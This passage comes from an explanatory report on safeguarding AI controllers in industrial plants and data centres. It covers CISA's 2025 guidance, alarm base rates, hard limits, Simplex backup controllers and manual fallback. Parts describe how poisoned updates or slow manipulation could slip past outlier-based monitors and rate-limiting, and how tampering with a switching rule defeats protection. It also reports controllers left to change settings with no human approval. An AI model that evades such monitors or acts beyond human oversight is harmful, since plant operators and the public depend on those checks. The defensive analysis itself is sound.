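Luo and colleagues also found that their model predicted energy use well while ignoring the controller's actions, because the conventional controller that had produced the training data rarely varied many of its settings. Ordinary checks of prediction accuracy missed this fault, which made the model useless for choosing between actions. They wrote tests that changed one setting at a time, for example the chiller's target temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit, and compared the predicted effect with what engineers expected.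 Such tests might also expose a poisoned update, but only if the poisoning affected a relationship they tested.

Google, Meta, Equinix and ENEOS report savings and stable operation, but they do not say how long their monitoring would take to detect a controller that was getting worse. The controller in China ran for at most a few weeks at a time, too briefly to show a decline over months.

### The guidance of December 2025

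On 3 December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published the fullest official advice on AI in operational technology. It sorts uses of AI by the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing a plant's computers into levels.

| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models or identify deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers | Detecting local anomalies, balancing loads, maintaining a known safe state |
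| 2 | Supervision of one process | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs, making recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Improving workflows, analysing data for threats |

The examples at levels 2 and 3 only inform people, but the controllers at ENEOS and in the data centres change settings without anyone's approval. CISA advises operators to limit this kind of control unless a person is involved. Where AI keeps updating the control logic, CISA recommends requiring a person to step in at certain points, for example when the process crosses a safety threshold or another sensor gives a conflicting reading. ENEOS had a person approve every change for six months and then stopped requiring approval, and Equinix presents the lack of human intervention as an advantage.

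The guidance treats model drift as a threat to safety and availability. It advises operators to define a known good state, or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that they know when to maintain the system or restore it from a backup. It also advises them to set safe operating bounds that reveal drift, and says they can move from fixed thresholds to anomaly detection as their methods mature. The agencies recommend continually refining models with new plant data. They warn about data poisoning, but they do not explain how to tell whether the new data reflect wear or manipulation, the retraining dilemma described earlier.

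CISA recommends setting thresholds at which the plant falls back to a system without AI, for example if the AI performs too poorly. Emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI, and contracts with suppliers should let the operator switch AI features off. CISA also says that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these plants.

All of this is voluntary, and the guidance sets no targets for detection delay, false alarms or how long a fallback must last. Its hypothetical case of an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead includes numerical goals for downtime and maintenance costs, but requires only that alarm errors be rare. The guidance's worked example of monitoring also concerns an advisory system that cannot change settings. The example uses a statistical test to look for outliers in the AI's predictions, and a slow shift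 might never produce one. The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards mostly address office computing and that AI may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires.

### The time budget

An operator can set a target for detection delay by starting from the time to harm, since detection, diagnosis and response must all fit within it. If a process takes ten hours to cause damage, diagnosis takes six and the response takes two, the monitor has two hours to raise the alarm.

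For the water tank whose gauge drifts by 1 cm a day, comparing two gauges would reveal the drift within a day, leaving more than four weeks to replace the faulty one. At Buncefield, operators had only about two and a quarter hours to respond after the gauge stuck, and stopping the flow required a telephone call to another terminal.

Diagnosis can take longer than detection. In the simulated oilfield described earlier, the monitor misidentified most attacks when it first raised the alarm and was much more accurate six hours later. Operators can avoid this delay by switching to the fallback first and investigating afterwards, but then every false alarm causes a switch. In the Trane buildings, an unnecessary switch would have lost at most a day's energy savings. At ENEOS, it might force operators to go back to adjusting valves every 15 minutes.

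Surveys of cyber incidents give some idea of how fast organisations respond. SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025) says that organisations detected nearly half of all incidents within 24 hours, based on a survey of more than 330 industrial security professionals. The survey itself, the *2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey*, found that they contained 60% of incidents within 48 hours but took more than a month to fix nearly 20%. Lee reports that Dragos, which sells monitoring, found that industrial organisations took an average of 42 days to detect and contain ransomware, compared with five days for those with comprehensive monitoring.

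These figures are probably optimistic for slow manipulation, because a survey can include only incidents that somebody noticed. A response within 48 hours would be fast enough for the drifting gauge but too slow for the simulated gas-separation plant described at the start, which had about 14 hours left when its trigger fired. A process like that needs an automatic response, or operators who can switch to the fallback without waiting for the security team.

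### Why most alarms would be false

Attacks on any one plant are rare, so even a good monitor will raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a plant suffers one slow manipulation in 20 years and its monitor has a 90% chance of detecting it. The table shows what share of alarms would be genuine.

| Mean time between false alarms | False alarms in 20 years | Share of alarms that are genuine |
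|---|---|---|
| One day | 7,300 | 1 in 8,100 |
| One month | 240 | 1 in 270 |
| One year | 20 | 1 in 23 |
| Ten years | 2 | 1 in 3 |

Raising the chance of detection from 90% to 100% would barely change the last column, but making false alarms rarer changes it a great deal. According to detection theory, reducing false alarms also lengthens the detection delay. CISA advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the base rate, which is how often the real event occurs.

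The table leaves out alarms caused by wear and faulty instruments. If these occur four times a year, they add 80 alarms in 20 years, so with one false alarm a year only about one alarm in 110 would indicate an attack. But an operator would want to know about these faults anyway, so a monitor that finds worn valves and drifting gauges can justify its cost even if no attack ever comes. Staff are also more likely to investigate its alarms if they often find something to repair. However, they may come to expect a fault every time, as the staff did at Maroochy.

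A plant also monitors many signals. If each of 1,000 signals produced one false alarm a month, operators would get about 33 false alarms a day. ISA-18.2, the industrial standard on alarm management, treats an average of about one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day, as acceptable for one operator, and about twice that as the most an operator can manage. The false alarms alone would make up almost a quarter of the acceptable number.

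The standard also reserves the word "alarm" for conditions that need a timely response from the operator. A gauge that will cause trouble in three weeks does not need that response, so it would make more sense to send the warning to a maintenance engineer, who has time to investigate it, than to the night operator.

### Hard limits and independent safety systems

Some protections work without detecting that anything is wrong with the controller. The simplest is a hard limit on its commands, like the one the Equinix gateway enforces. The limit has to be outside the learned rule. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), a Yokogawa consultant explains that the company's controllers learn to stay within set boundaries through penalties during training. Corrupted training could weaken these boundaries, but it could not change the separate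 rule-based limits that ENEOS added.

External checks also seem to work better in normal operation. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a cooling controller that first learned by imitation. The system then corrected its unsafe commands. This controller broke temperature limits far less often than one that relied on penalties.

A hard limit cannot prevent harm that occurs within it. A corrupted controller could cancel out the 9% to 13% energy savings of the Trane system, or wear out a pump by switching it on and off too often, without exceeding any temperature limit. A limit on a measured quantity also depends on the measurement being accurate.

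Choosing the limits is difficult too. Facility managers could tell Luo and colleagues whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they found it hard to list every rule in advance. Some combinations of limits left the controller with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the conventional controller also broke them, and the team had to revise them.

Zhan and colleagues also limited how fast commands could change by averaging each new command with the previous four. With a command every five minutes, a sudden bad setting takes 20 minutes to have its full effect. The delay gives a monitor time to react to an abrupt fault, but the averaging hardly affects a change that develops over weeks.

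An independent safety system can stop the process no matter which controller is running it. The ENEOS manager said that the AI model "was never the only safety barrier". A safety system protects against overflow, overpressure and similar dangers, but it does not prevent poor product quality or gradual wear while the plant stays within its limits. It can also fail unnoticed, as the switch at Buncefield did, or be attacked itself, as happened in 2017. It needs its own sensors, because if it shares the controller's gauge, it will receive the same false reading.

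### A verified backup controller

Shutting a plant down is expensive, so engineers may prefer to switch to a simpler controller. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the process, and a simple controller that engineers have verified as safe serves as the backup. A switching rule lets the complex controller continue only while the backup could still keep the plant safe if it took over. Engineers therefore don't have to trust the complex controller or know why it is misbehaving.

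In the water tank, the simple controller could close the inlet valve. If the inlet can raise the level by at most 2 cm a minute and the valve takes three minutes to close, the water could rise another 6 cm after the switch to the simple controller. If the gauge may also be wrong by up to 5 cm, the switch has to happen by a reading of 0.99 m to prevent an overflow at 1.1 m. The tank's normal high mark is 0.8 m, so a sound controller would rarely trigger the switch.

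The calculation fails if the gauge is wrong by more than the 5 cm allowed, or if the valve has slowed with age. The architecture protects only against the dangers engineers included when they defined "safe", so a controller that slowly wastes energy or shortens the life of a pump could stay in charge indefinitely. An attacker who can alter the switching rule or the backup controller can defeat the protection, so both need to run somewhere the attacker cannot reach.

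A suitable backup may also be hard to find. ENEOS chose its distillation tower for learned control because conventional controllers had not managed it well. A simple controller might still keep the tower safe, but it would probably use more steam or produce lower-purity butadiene. Finding a backup for data-centre cooling is easier, because conventional controllers already did the whole job at a somewhat higher cost.

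### Running the plant by hand

If no automatic controller can take over, people have to run the plant, and few organisations could do so for long. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) reports that, in November 2026, an industry coalition cited a SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. Practising manual operation evidently does not ensure that an organisation can keep it up for days, since 56% of organisations in a 2023 SANS Institute survey had a documented plan for reduced or manual operation during a cyber incident and had practised it.

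Repairing a learned controller could take much longer than 48 hours. Chemical Processing reports that, according to Yokogawa's consultant, deploying one normally takes one to two years, and Zhan and colleagues needed more than a year of records to train theirs. Restoring an earlier version would be much faster, but after a slow manipulation engineers may not know which version was the last good one. Plants that adopt learned control therefore have a strong reason to keep the old automatic controller in working order.

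People also lose skills they do not use. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can leave staff unable to run equipment manually during a failure. At ENEOS, operators once adjusted the two valves almost a hundred times a day. After four years of automatic control, a newer operator may never have adjusted them unless the plant has arranged regular practice.

Manual operation or a conventional controller can replace a corrupted rule, but neither solves the problem of a false reading. Both may depend on the instrument that gave the reading, as the supervisors at Buncefield did.
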